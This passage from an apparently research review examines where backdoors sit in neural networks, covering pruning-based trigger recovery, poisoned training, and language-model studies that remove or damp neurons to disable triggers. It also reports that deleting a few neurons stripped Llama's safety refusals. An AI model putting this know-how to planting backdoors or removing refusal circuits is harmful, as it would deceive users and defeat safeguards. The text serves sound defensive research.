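As a control, described in the appendix, Chen and colleagues repeated the search on a network trained on clean CIFAR-10. The pruned version needed patches of 240 to 476 for every label. If extreme pruning usually made networks favour one class, one of these numbers should have been small. The small patches in the main results are therefore probably related to the poisoned data. A trigger detector could have survived pruning, or the network could be biased towards the target label.

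Which of these is right may not matter for finding the target label, since a strong bias would reveal it just as well. The subnetworks identified the correct label in every row of the table, while the dense network got one wrong. In the appendix, they also succeeded on a set of faces with 1,283 classes, where the dense network failed. However, the score wrongly indicated a Trojan ticket in two of ten runs on clean data, and it failed to locate the right subnetwork in three of ten runs of the attack with unchanged labels.

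Contrary to the main text, the most heavily pruned subnetwork did not always need the smallest patch. On CIFAR-100, a less sparse subnetwork needed a patch of 63.0, less than half the size of the most heavily pruned subnetwork's patch. It identified the right label, and its recovered trigger succeeded 83.3% of the time. This subnetwork still classified clean images, so it cannot be giving almost everything the target label, as the near-chance subnetwork might be. Its result is therefore better evidence that pruning can make a trigger easier to recover.

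### Whether the mask or the values hold the trigger

Ten steps of further training lowered the attack success of the chosen subnetwork. Chen and colleagues infer that the trigger is mostly encoded in the mask rather than in the weight values.

Their result suggests otherwise. The subnetworks before and after the ten steps have the same mask and differ only in their values. If the mask held most of the backdoor, changing the values should have made little difference. The drop shows that the values matter, at least for this mask.

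A bias towards the target label would also disappear quickly. If the batch size was the usual 128, ten steps use 1,280 training images, of which only about 13 carry the trigger. A subnetwork that gives nearly every image the target label is wrong on almost nine in ten, so training strongly penalises that answer.

The mask can hold enough information to encode the rule. At 0.05% density, specifying which 135 of the 270,000 weights it selects takes about 1,700 bits, while a patch of 5 × 5 pixels with three 8-bit colour values each takes at most 600 bits. This shows only that the claim is possible.

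Chen and colleagues found that one-shot magnitude pruning and SNIP produced a Trojan ticket, whereas random pruning did not. This doesn't show whether the response to the trigger comes from the mask or the weight values, because magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights and so selects both positions and values. A better test would be to reset the surviving weights to their starting values without retraining, as Christopherson and colleagues did with clothing pictures. If a poisoned network still responded to the trigger after this reset, and rarely gave the target label without the trigger, the response would be due to the mask.

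### Backdoors that survive ordinary pruning

Other studies find that pruning to lower sparsity also leaves the backdoor in place. *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) studies federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. Yin, Yuan and colleagues found tickets early in training by removing whole channels, the convolutional equivalent of neurons, instead of single weights. The table shows their results for a white square trigger on VGG-16.

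| Data | Channels removed | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 93.3% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 92.6% | 92.3% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 72.0% | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70% | 69.9% | 63.0% | 90.6% |

On CIFAR-10, pruning hardly affected either behaviour. On CIFAR-100, it lowered clean accuracy by 7.0 points in backdoored tickets and 2.1 points in clean tickets, while attack success rose slightly. Yin and colleagues retrained the tickets on clean data to measure clean accuracy and on poisoned data to measure attack success, so the two measurements come from different trained networks. They show that a ticket's structure can learn either behaviour, not that one set of weights kept both. The CIFAR-100 results therefore only resemble the beginning of the separation in *Quarantine*.

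Yin and colleagues also compared the masks of clean and backdoored tickets. Two clean runs with the same random seed gave identical masks, while a clean and a backdoored VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 agreed on only 67% to 77% of the channels. They conclude that poisoning changes the ticket but leaves most of the important neurons in it.

However, chance agreement is high here. Two random masks that each keep 30% of the channels agree on 58% of them (0.3² + 0.7²), including channels that both remove. The measured figure for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at that density was also 58%, so there is no sign of a preserved core in that case. Repeating an identical run is also a poor baseline, because replacing some clean images with other clean images might change the mask as much as poisoning does. The test with ten simulated devices, each with different data, is more informative. The masks from the three devices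 with poisoned data were visibly less similar to the others.

Pruning inactive neurons can fail even when the attacker has not tried to evade it. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) studied spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, on recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness. The trigger altered only the timing of those changes, and the poisoned recordings kept their correct labels. In the layer before the output, they then deleted the neurons that fired least on clean data, stopping when clean accuracy had fallen by four points.

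Attack success did not change in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. In the other three it fell by 12 to 28 points, but the results varied so much between runs that these drops may be due to chance. Riaño and colleagues argue that pruning failed because the network learns the trigger with neurons that also process clean recordings, so no inactive neurons hold the backdoor.

They did not measure which neurons responded to the trigger, so this remains a hypothesis. They argue in part that such poison never alters the weights directly, but neither did the relabelled images in *BadNets*, which still produced neurons specific to the trigger. The type of trigger may matter more than the labels, because a patch adds a pattern that clean images lack, whereas a change in timing rearranges activity already there. The experiment also left out the second stage of fine-pruning, training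 on clean data, which weakened or removed the backdoor when Liu and colleagues made clean and triggered inputs share neurons.

### Training the trigger into a replaceable part

Instead of searching for the backdoor afterwards, a defender who controls training can influence where it forms. Wang and colleagues divide a classifier into a large "stem", which processes the image, and a small "head", which chooses the label. Their method has two stages:

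1. Train the classifier on the poisoned data, and at the same time train an extra branch to redraw the original image from the stem's output. The stem has to preserve the image's details, which discourages it from turning every triggered image into something that looks like the target class.
2. Discard the extra branch and the head. Freeze the stem and train a new head from random weights on a small set of clean images.

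Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data poisoned, this lowered average attack success from 98.0% to 4.8% and clean accuracy from 88.5% to 82.9%. On German traffic signs, attack success fell from 97.9% to 1.4%, and clean accuracy fell by just over one point.

The following comparison uses a 14-layer CIFAR-10 network to show what each part of the method contributes. The two triggers are a watermark and a faint pattern over the whole image.

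| Redraws the image in training | Final layers replaced | Attack success, faint pattern | Attack success, watermark | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3 | 99.99% | 51.9% | 84–85% |
| Yes | None | 99.96% | 99.8% | 88–89% |
| Yes | 1 | 99.99% | 99.6% | 88% |
| Yes | 3 | 0.7% | 12.7% | 80–84% |
| Yes | 5 | 0.4% | 13.8% | 74–77% |

When the network was trained without the extra branch, replacing its last three layers left the faint-pattern backdoor intact and removed about half the watermark's effect. Ordinary training had therefore put much of the backdoor in the first 11 layers, in an amount that depended on the trigger. With the extra branch, replacing the same three layers nearly eliminated the faint-pattern backdoor, so what else a network has to learn can change where it stores a trigger.

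The stem contains information about the trigger because it needs that information to reconstruct a triggered image. The link between the pattern and the target label moves into the head, and a new head trained on clean images gets no training signal for that link.

The head must also be able to compute the link. When the head was a single layer, replacing it had no effect, even with the extra branch. One layer may be too simple to pick out the trigger from features that still describe the whole image, in which case the stem has to pick it out. Replacing five layers instead of three barely changed attack success but lowered clean accuracy by up to 11 points, because the clean set of about 2,500 images was too small to retrain so much of the network.

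## Whether language models keep a backdoor separate from normal behaviour

With the extra branch, Wang and colleagues' image classifier recognised the trigger in one part and linked it to the target label in another. Large language models may similarly detect a trigger with parts that are hardly used for normal text, then produce the triggered behaviour with parts that normal text also relies on. Studies that search for neurons to delete therefore tend to find a separate backdoor, while studies of the components that shape the output tend to find one that shares parts with normal behaviour.

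### Learning which neurons to remove

The best evidence for separation comes from *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune two models with about eight billion weights each, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. A nonsense phrase made the model refuse to answer in one version, the letters "cf" made it comply with harmful requests in another, and poetic phrasing made it misclassify news articles in a third.

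They then looked for circuits, meaning small sets of components that carry out one behaviour. Their unit is the neuron, which they define as a single output of any weight matrix in the attention or MLP parts of the model. (The MLP is the part of each layer that processes each position in a text separately.) The search leaves the weights alone and learns two masks over the neurons, a "clean" mask that should lose the backdoor and a "backdoor" mask that should keep little else:

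1. Give every neuron a score in each mask, and keep the neuron if a sigmoid function of the score is above 0.5.
2. Run the network under the clean mask. Penalise it if it fails to give the model's normal answer, whether or not the prompt contains the trigger.
3. Run the network under the backdoor mask. Reward it for giving the attacker's output on triggered prompts and for departing from the normal answer on clean ones.
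4. Add a penalty of 0.5 for each neuron missing from the clean mask, 5 for each neuron in the backdoor mask and 1 for each neuron in both.
5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent, treating the cut-off at 0.5 as a straight line with slope one in the backward pass.

The search used 100 examples. The table shows what happened when Yu and colleagues removed the neurons that the clean mask left out. "Other prompts" come from datasets that neither the fine-tuning nor the search used. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

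| Model | Triggered behaviour | Neurons removed | Attack success, similar prompts | Attack success, other prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.4% | 68.8% → 67.2% |
| | Harmful answers | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 69.4% → 67.9% |
| | Wrong category | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% | 69.7% → 66.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 75.5% → 75.7% |
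| | Harmful answers | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 76.1% → 74.6% |
| | Wrong category | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% | 77.2% → 76.3% |

The models still worked after the neurons were removed. On triggered prompts, the Llama model with the refusal backdoor scored 2.9% for word overlap with reference answers. Removing the neurons raised this to 52.7%, close to the 50.1% it scored before it had a backdoor. When Yu and colleagues left out the straight-line approximation in step 5, attack success also fell to zero, but so did accuracy on school mathematics problems, and the MMLU score dropped to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. Attack success alone therefore doesn't show whether a model still works.

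Removing whole attention heads separated the refusal backdoor from normal behaviour less cleanly than removing neurons did. Deleting 3.61% of Llama's heads left attack success at 6.6% on similar prompts and 14.4% on others, with MMLU at 68.1%. The backdoor therefore depends on some heads.

### What the removed neurons show

A small set of neurons can evidently switch the backdoor off. This doesn't show that the backdoor is stored in those neurons, because the search optimised the clean mask to switch it off. In Csordás and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the search selected weights only for their ability to perform one sum, so it was more surprising that removing them left the other sum intact.

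Behaviours other than backdoors can also depend on small circuits. Yu and colleagues used the same method on Llama's refusal of harmful requests, which its developer had trained through ordinary safety training on a much larger scale than the backdoors. Removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0.8% to 96.9%, while its MMLU score fell from 69.7% to 64.2%.

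The backdoor mask is harder to interpret. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, it keeps 1.7% of the neurons. With only these neurons, the model refuses every triggered prompt but almost no clean ones. Yu and colleagues call this circuit "orthogonal" to normal abilities. By their figures, however, the neurons shared by the two masks also make up 1.7% of the model, so nearly the whole backdoor circuit is also in the network that has lost the backdoor. Allowing for rounding, the circuit contains at most about an eighth of the neurons whose removal disabled the trigger.

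The circuit produces the refusal alone but not when the rest of the clean network surrounds it, which would be odd if both masks described the same mechanism. Perhaps other neurons normally counteract the circuit. The search may also have assembled a new route from trigger to refusal, which a control like Béna and Goodman's search on random networks could help test. The overlap between the masks suggests that the backdoor and normal behaviour rely on some of the same neurons. The penalties favoured dropping a shared neuron from the clean mask over keeping it in both, so normal behaviour probably needed the shared neurons that remained, unless the search stopped too early.

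### Damping neurons that react to the trigger

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, choose neurons by their activity instead of learning a mask. All their backdoors make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They planted some by fine-tuning and others by editing the weights directly, in five models with seven to nine billion weights. The defender does not need to know the trigger:

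1. Search for a three-token string that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones.
2. Measure the average activity of each MLP neuron on harmful requests with this string, and compare it with the average on normal prompts.
3. Select the neurons whose activity rises sharply or changes sign.
4. Multiply their weights by a small factor. The paper gives both 0.1 and 0.01 as its standard setting.

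This changed only about 0.1% of the neurons. Mean attack success fell from 65.2% to 2.9% for the strings found in step 1 and to 2.5% for the original triggers. The models kept about 97% of their performance on conversation, programming and everyday instructions. An ordinary pruning method left attack success at 29.9%. On Llama-2-70B, the approach reduced attack success from 56.5% to 7.3%.

This is weaker evidence for separation than SafeSeek's, because performance on normal tasks collapsed when Li and colleagues reduced the same neurons' weights almost to zero. The neurons therefore seem to contribute to normal tasks too, and the defence succeeds because weakening them disrupts the backdoor before it does much harm to normal performance.

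The strings found in step 1 look like gibberish and have little or no semantic relation to the real triggers. Damping the neurons that react to these strings still disables the real triggers, so different strings seem to produce the harmful answer through a shared mechanism. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports something similar for attention. Making a single head in certain layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attend equally to all positions lowered attack success by 38.2% to 60.2% across several triggers.

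That common route may be part of how the model decides whether to refuse, since triggered harmful requests produced internal activity increasingly like that of harmless requests. Li and colleagues could test how much of the route came from the backdoor by running the same search on models without one. If the search found similar strings and neurons there, the damping would be a general defence against attempts to get round refusals, and weak evidence about where the backdoor is.

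### Pruning without looking for the trigger

If backdoors generally occupied a few separate weights, cruder pruning might also remove them before damaging the rest of the model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on models with one billion to 70 billion weights. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, mostly with 10% of the examples poisoned. One kind of backdoor stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and another made its replies strongly negative in tone.

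They removed attention heads, MLP layers or individual weights. For individual weights, they chose the smallest in the whole network, the smallest in each layer, or a random selection. They tested each of the five methods at 0%, 10%, 50% and 90% sparsity, and report these approximate averages:

| Backdoor | Pruning | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops refusals | None | 21% | About 58% |
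| | 50% of heads | 10% | 43–45% |
| | 50% of MLP layers | 7% | 43–45% |
| | 50% of individual weights | 2% | 30% |
| Negative tone | None | 46% | 58% |
| | 50% of heads or MLP layers | 26% | 44% |
| | 90% | 61–81% | 24% |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the refusal-suppressing backdoor is more localised than general ability, because structured pruning (removing attention heads or MLP layers) at least halved the backdoor's success while the models kept about 75% of their original MMLU score. But guessing scores 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question. Counting only the score above chance, the pruned models kept just 55% to 60% of their ability. Removing heads left 48% of the attack success and removing MLP layers left 33%, so only MLP pruning weakened the backdoor clearly more than it weakened general ability.

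The way the attack is scored may explain part of that gap. An attack counts as a success only if the model's answer carries out the harmful request, and a damaged model may no longer be capable of this even if it still detects the trigger.

The negative-tone backdoor shows no such gap. At 50% sparsity, the models kept 57% of their attack success and 58% of their above-chance MMLU score. At 90%, attack success rose while MMLU fell to chance. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor persists and may even grow stronger. It could also be a measurement problem like the one in *Quarantine*. If the language model used as a judge rates broken text as strongly negative, a model damaged by pruning will score well without responding to the trigger. Testing the same pruned models on prompts without the trigger would show which explanation is right.

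None of these tests included retraining, so their results reflect general damage to the model as well as the backdoor's location, as with the one-step pruning of LLaMA-2-7B described earlier. Still, the difference between the two backdoors shows that pruning does not always remove a trigger before it removes general ability.

### Triggers that switch the language

All the backdoors so far in this section were added to finished models. Gaperon's developers instead put two harmless triggers into the pretraining text of their models, which have one billion, eight billion and 24 billion weights. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model switch from English to French, and the other from English to German.

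In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the attention heads that respond to triggers for switching the output language with the heads that normally control it. They used activation patching, which copies one component's activity from one run of a model into another. To find trigger heads, they ran the model on English text followed by a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. To find language heads, they did the same without triggers, copying from runs with French or German text into runs with English text.

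The ten most influential heads of each kind had an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 across model sizes and languages, meaning that three to six of the ten heads were the same. The eight-billion-weight model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average, an overlap below 0.01. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, used many of the same heads, so the triggers did not create this language system.

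The shared heads also produced similar signals under the trigger and under ordinary text in the same language. For the most influential shared head, the average outputs in these two cases had a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Similarity between French and German outputs was much closer to zero. The comparison matters because a head contains many weights, so two functions could share a head without using the same weights or producing the same signal.

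Lasnier and colleagues then removed the shared heads and measured perplexity on the French and German continuations. German perplexity rose more than it did when they removed random heads, with or without the trigger. For French, removing the shared heads made almost no difference in the two larger models. They suggest that the models, which were trained on a lot of French, have other ways of producing it. The French result shows that a head can influence a behaviour without being necessary for it, so we can't infer from the overlap how much of the backdoor would survive without these heads.

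### The trigger's path through the layers

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the eight-billion-weight Gaperon, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31. They scored the output by how strongly the model favoured French words over English ones, and calculated how much of the trigger's effect each component restored:

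recovery = (score after patching − score with corrupted trigger) / (score with intact trigger − score with corrupted trigger)

For example, if the score is 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with a corrupted trigger, a component that raises the score from −0.9 to 3.1 restores 4.0 of the 6.4-point difference, or about 62%.

The signal goes through three stages:

- **Layers 3 to 7:** Many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens at the last position in the text. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%.
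- **Middle layers:** The signal stays at that position, but the model's internal state does not look French. Simple classifiers trained to tell French from English label it English through most of these layers.
- **Layer 31:** The last MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words. It accounts for about 63% of the effect.

The early stage responds more to the trigger's words than to their order. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders, but only 69.8% when fully reversed. With the tokens scrambled across the words, the model favoured French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

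Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal, or perpendicular, to the model's normal direction for French. The classifiers show that the signal is hard to read as French, but it is less certain that the signal is orthogonal. When the researchers tried to measure the angle directly, they found no stable French direction in layers 16 to 29 to compare the signal with.

They also replaced the model's state at the last position with its state from a run with a corrupted trigger, which stopped the switch to French at any layer. This is unsurprising near the output, because the model predicts the next word from that position, but in the earlier layers it shows that the model doesn't reread the trigger from other positions. The replacement erased everything the model had computed at the last position, including what it needed for ordinary text. It sometimes produced nonsense as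 a result, so a defender could not use it as a clean repair.

### A separate detector with shared output

A network with three weights shows how a backdoor can be easy to remove and still share parts with normal behaviour:

h = max(0, 1 · c + 3 · t)
French score = 2 · h

Here c is 1 when the text is already in French, and t is 1 when the trigger is present. French text gives a score of 2, and English text with the trigger gives 6. Deleting the weight of 3 disables the trigger and doesn't change the score for French text, while deleting the output weight of 2 disables both the trigger and the response to French text.

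Normal French uses the weights of 1 and 2, and the trigger uses those of 3 and 2. They share one of the three weights, an overlap of 0.33. A removal search that protects normal behaviour would choose the weight of 3 and correctly report a separate backdoor. A study of the weights closest to the output would find the weight of 2 and, also correctly, report a shared one.

The Gaperon results fit this picture fairly well. Early layers assemble a signal specific to the trigger, and the last MLP handles it together with the model's normal language signals. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which broke the activity of the two smaller Gaperon models into simpler features, also describes the triggers as redirecting an ability the models already have. It warns that harmful behaviour may be routed differently, since safety training usually suppresses it.

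The same account would explain why SafeSeek needed to remove so little. These models can already refuse, so for a refusal backdoor they only have to learn to recognise the phrase and connect it to refusal. It would also explain why the critical neurons in Li and colleagues' study still matter for normal tasks, if many of them belong to the shared part.

The existence of a separate detector is still partly an inference. In Gaperon, nobody has yet removed the early stage and shown that the model can still use French, and the heads that assemble the trigger may also have other functions. In SafeSeek, removing the neurons might interrupt the backdoor somewhere after detection. Testing whether those neurons activate only on the trigger would check this directly.

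### Weights that can hold a backdoor and weights that do

Training only part of a network shows where a backdoor can fit, but locating a particular backdoor requires changing the trained network and observing the effect. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on a small language model with 14.2 million weights.

The model has a memory that includes a table of stored values, which it looks up using recent tokens. Further weights transform these values, and gates control how much of them enters the main computation. Fogel and colleagues froze everything outside the memory and trained a backdoor into the memory alone. When they froze the table too, attack success was 90.3% and ordinary accuracy was 98.5%. When training could also change a few table entries, attack success was 96.6% and ordinary accuracy was 99.6%. The memory's other weights can therefore hold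 a backdoor without any change to the table.

Fogel and colleagues then intervened in the version where both parts had changed. Replacing the values that the trigger retrieved with clean ones cut attack success to 0.15%, and closing the gates cut it to 0.32%. Combining clean gates with the backdoored model's transformed values left attack success at 95.1%, while combining the backdoored model's gates with clean transformed values gave only 8.9%. Training could have stored the backdoor in the gates, but in this model nearly all of it was in the values.

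Training could change only the memory, so the backdoor had to run through it. The result gives little evidence of where unrestricted fine-tuning would put a trigger, just as Adewuyi and colleagues' random masks do not show where a task normally belongs.

### Catching the trigger in the lower layers

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, based a defence on where in a model a trigger can fit. They froze the 12-layer RoBERTa-base and trained small classifiers on the output of each layer, using film reviews of which 5% were poisoned. Classifiers on the lowest layers quickly learned to give poisoned reviews the attacker's label, but did badly on clean ones. The output of these layers is enough to detect an odd word or a biblical style, but judging a review requires more information about its meaning.

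The defence attaches such a classifier, called a honeypot, to the first layer during fine-tuning. The honeypot trains with a loss that favours examples it already finds easy, so it learns mainly from the poisoned ones. For each example, the method then calculates

W = honeypot's loss on the example / main model's recent average loss

and the main model ignores the example if W is below 0.1. Suppose the main model's average loss is 0.6. A poisoned review on which the honeypot has a loss of 0.02 gives W = 0.03, so the main model doesn't learn from it. A clean review with a loss of 0.6 gives W = 1 and stays in. After training, the defender throws the honeypot away.

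The results below are for RoBERTa-base on film reviews. Without the defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, and clean accuracy was about 94%.

| Trigger | Attack success with honeypot | Clean accuracy with honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 6.6% | 93.7% |
| Inserted sentence | 7.7% | 92.4% |
| Biblical style | 20.9% | 93.2% |
| Unusual grammar | 22.9% | 93.3% |

On BERT-base, the corresponding attack success rates were 10.9%, 8.0%, 25.9% and 29.0%. In Tang and colleagues' comparison on RoBERTa-base, Zhu and colleagues' method of restricting fine-tuning left much more of the backdoor in place, with attack success rates of 52.2% for inserted-sentence triggers and 59.1% for unusual-grammar triggers.

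Attaching the honeypot to any of layers 0 to 3 kept the attack success rate of a rare-word trigger below 10%, but the rate rose when the honeypot was attached to layers 4 to 6. Features for the main task are easier to read from these later layers, which makes it harder to use the honeypot to distinguish poisoned reviews from clean ones.

The honeypot experiment does not locate a backdoor in an ordinary fine-tuned model, although its result looks similar to the early detection of triggers in Gaperon. RoBERTa's lower layers represent words and phrasing, so the trigger could be detectable there before the model had seen any poisoned data. The honeypot makes the trigger easy to learn outside the main model, then stops the main model from learning it.

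### Narrow fine-tuning compared with pretraining

The backdoors most clearly separate from normal behaviour were added to finished models, while the clearest cases of sharing come from pretraining. The difference plausibly comes from how the backdoor is learned. Yu and colleagues used only about 100 poisoned examples to fine-tune a model that could already refuse, so training could leave most of the network unchanged and add a short connection. During pretraining, the trigger and the normal ability develop together, so there are many chances for the same weights to be used for both.

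*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives similar evidence. It describes a small open model trained to answer simple factual questions correctly, but to agree with any wrong answer the user suggests when a short phrase appears at the start. The backdoor works almost every time, and the model's accuracy without the phrase is about 88%. According to the title, the trigger can be read from the fine-tuned weights.

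But the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to the type of training:

| Study | When the backdoor was added | Triggered behaviour | Unit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning | Refusal, harmful answers, wrong category | Neurons, heads | Learned removal |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuning or direct editing | Harmful answers | Neurons | Damping |
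| Hughes and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Harmful answers, negative tone | Weights, heads, MLP layers | General pruning |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Pretraining | Change of language | Heads | Patching, overlap, removal |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Pretraining | Change of language | Heads, layers | Patching |

Fine-tuning does not guarantee that a backdoor stays separate from normal behaviour. Pruning did not separate the negative-tone backdoor, which was added by fine-tuning, whereas the French trigger had its own signal in the middle layers even though it was learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning with LoRA does not necessarily confine a backdoor to a few neurons either, because its update can slightly change every neuron in a layer.

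When SafeSeek removes neurons, it also deletes what they learned in pretraining. A more precise test would restore only those neurons' original weights and keep the rest of the fine-tuning, much like subtracting a small part of a backdoor vector. If the backdoor disappeared, that would show it needed at least some of the fine-tuning changes to those neurons.

Researchers could compare the two kinds of training fairly by pretraining a model like Gaperon without the triggers, then adding the same French trigger by fine-tuning. They could then measure head overlap and run SafeSeek's search on both versions. If the fine-tuned trigger shared fewer heads with normal French and took fewer neurons to remove, that would mean narrow fine-tuning makes backdoors look more separate than they are after pretraining.
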